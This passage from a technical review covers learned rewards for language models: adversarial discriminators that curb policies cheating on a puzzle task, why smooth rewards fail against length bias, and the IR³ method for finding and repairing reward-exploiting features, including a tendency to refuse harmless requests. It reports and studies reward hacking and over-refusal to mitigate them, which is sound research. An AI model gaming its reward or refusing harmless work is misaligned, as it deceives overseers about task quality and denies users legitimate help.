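The discriminator's reward strongly discourages cheating when it is common, but should encourage cheating when it is rarer than in the demonstrations. Ideal imitation would therefore settle at the demonstrations' rate of 10%, but the final rate implies that only about 2% of accepted responses cheat. Perhaps the discriminator could distinguish the policy's way of cheating from the demonstrations', or cheating had become too rare for the policy to learn from. Either way, matching the demonstrations does not fully explain the good result.

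Multiplying the two rewards also helps. When D is 0.10 for cheating and 0.90 for honest solutions, a cheating response earns 11% as much as an honest one. If the rewards were added, it would earn 1.10 against 1.90, or 58% as much. In the experiments, adding them worked about as well for bug fixing but discouraged cheating less. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also have been important. With that division, a single cheating response among seven rejected ones would get the same boost whether D was 0.10 or 0.90.

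#### The discriminator on its own

Damani and colleagues also trained policies on the discriminator's reward alone. These policies made small edits to code and rarely cheated on the puzzle, but their accuracy hardly improved on either task because the discriminator had learned what correct answers look like, not how to tell whether an answer is correct.

RARO's critic did much better than VARL's discriminator on a similar puzzle without a verifier. This may be because RARO's critic writes out its reasoning and compares two answers, whereas VARL's discriminator directly outputs a score for one answer. The ablations in *Escaping the Verifier* support this explanation, since removing either feature lowered accuracy to about the level of fine-tuning. However, the two studies used different models and demonstrations, so the comparison is only suggestive.

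### How preference reward models differ

Reward models trained on human preferences usually stay frozen while the policy trains, mainly because updating them requires people to compare new answers. A discriminator doesn't need these comparisons, since the algorithm already knows which answers came from the policy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts training methods by whether their supervision comes from verifiers, preferences or demonstrations.

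The discriminator's free labels show only whether the expert or the policy wrote an answer, whereas human comparisons show which answer is better. If the policy writes a better answer than the expert, a preference model can reward the improvement, but a discriminator that detects the difference will penalise it. Updating the discriminator protects against the policy drifting away from the demonstrations, but it also stops the policy from surpassing them. VARL partly avoids this limit because its verifier rewards correct answers even on problems where the demonstrations fail.

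The runs with frozen discriminators can't show how quickly a frozen preference model would fail, because a frozen discriminator was trained only to distinguish one early version of the policy from the expert. A preference model is usually trained on a wider range of answers, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments the true score rose for some time before it fell.

### Would a smoother reward prevent exploitation?

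A smooth reward for a robot changes little when a joint moves slightly. Text has no such natural measure of distance. "The answer is 4" and "The answer is 5" differ by one token, but a reward for mathematics must score them very differently. Limiting how much the reward can change per token would blur important differences like this one, as spectral normalisation may have done on the simplified Atari screens.

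One alternative is to limit the reward's slope with respect to the vectors that represent the tokens inside the network. But a gradient penalty usually acts at points between the expert's data and the policy's. A point halfway between two sentences' vectors generally doesn't correspond to any sentence, so the penalty would partly constrain the reward on inputs the policy can never produce.

Smoothness also can't prevent a policy from exploiting a gentle slope. In the example with bell curves, the frozen reward rises by only 0.00025 per token, yet it still favours ever longer answers. Scaling this reward down makes it even smoother, but if GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the policy's updates stay the same. A smoother reward could help against narrow peaks, such as one unusual phrase that earns a very high score. It is less likely to help against a steady bias, such as a reward that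 keeps rising with length.

The imitation experiments offer only indirect evidence about the effect of the discriminator's slope, because their main safeguards restrain the discriminator in other ways. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, replacing the 3B discriminator with a 7B one lowered the 3B student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. Huang and colleagues chose a 3B discriminator for their 7B policy because the training loss of a 7B one fell much faster, but they did not compare the resulting policies. Both observations fit the idea that a discriminator shouldn't become too certain too early, but neither study measured whether the smaller discriminator was smoother.

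VARL's summaries come closer to a test. Two stories with the same summary get the same reward, so the reward is flat across every difference the summary leaves out, including most differences in wording. Using summaries made training more stable, but it also removed the length artefact, which alone could explain the improvement. The summaries also show why it matters where a reward is smooth. The reward should stay the same when only the length or phrasing differs, but still change when the plot does.

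### Reconstructing the reward behind a tuned model

When a policy exploits a reward, it is often unclear which features it exploits. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for models already tuned on human preferences. It assumes access to the model before and after tuning, but not to the reward model used in tuning.

Suppose the tuned model, $\pi_E$, is the best possible policy for a reward R with a KL penalty of weight β for moving away from the original model, $\pi_0$. Then

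$$\frac{R}{\beta} = \log\frac{\pi_E}{\pi_0} + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

An ideal discriminator between the two models would output this log ratio. Beigi and colleagues therefore train a network to pick out the tuned model's response from among the original model's responses, using the same form of loss as GLARE. But both models stay fixed, and the purpose is to describe how they differ.

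The next step breaks this reward into parts. A sparse autoencoder expresses the network's last internal layer as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The reward is a linear function of that layer, so each feature contributes separately to the reward. IR³ then takes some responses known to exploit the reward and flags every feature whose average contribution on them is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual level.

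There are four ways to repair the model. Three retrain it on the reconstructed reward after either removing the flagged features, subtracting them as a penalty, or capping their total contribution. The fourth fine-tunes the model on its own responses that score well for legitimate reasons.

Beigi and colleagues tested IR³ on an artificial case of over-optimisation, a bias towards long answers, and a tendency to refuse harmless requests. The reconstructed rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.89 or higher. New policies trained on the reconstructed rewards had win rates within two points of 50% against the original tuned models. The flagged features ranked an exploiting response above a normal one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 58% to 79% for simpler indicators. The repairs reduced exploitation and kept the models' other abilities within 3% of their original level.

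The reconstruction assumes that tuning reached the best possible policy. If training stopped early, the log ratio describes only how far the model had moved, so IR³ can find features the model has already exploited but may miss those it would have exploited next. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can explain the same policy, but argue that the method needs only one that explains the change in behaviour.

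The search for exploited features needs examples of the exploit, so it can't be relied on to discover an unknown one. It may also miss an exploit that appears in nearly every response, because the feature's usual level is then already high. If all of a model's answers are too long, the known examples won't stand out.

The three repairs that use the reconstructed reward train the policy on another fixed learned reward. Removing the flagged features eliminates the known exploits, but the policy could learn new ones with longer training. The KL penalty makes this less likely by keeping the repaired model close to the tuned one.
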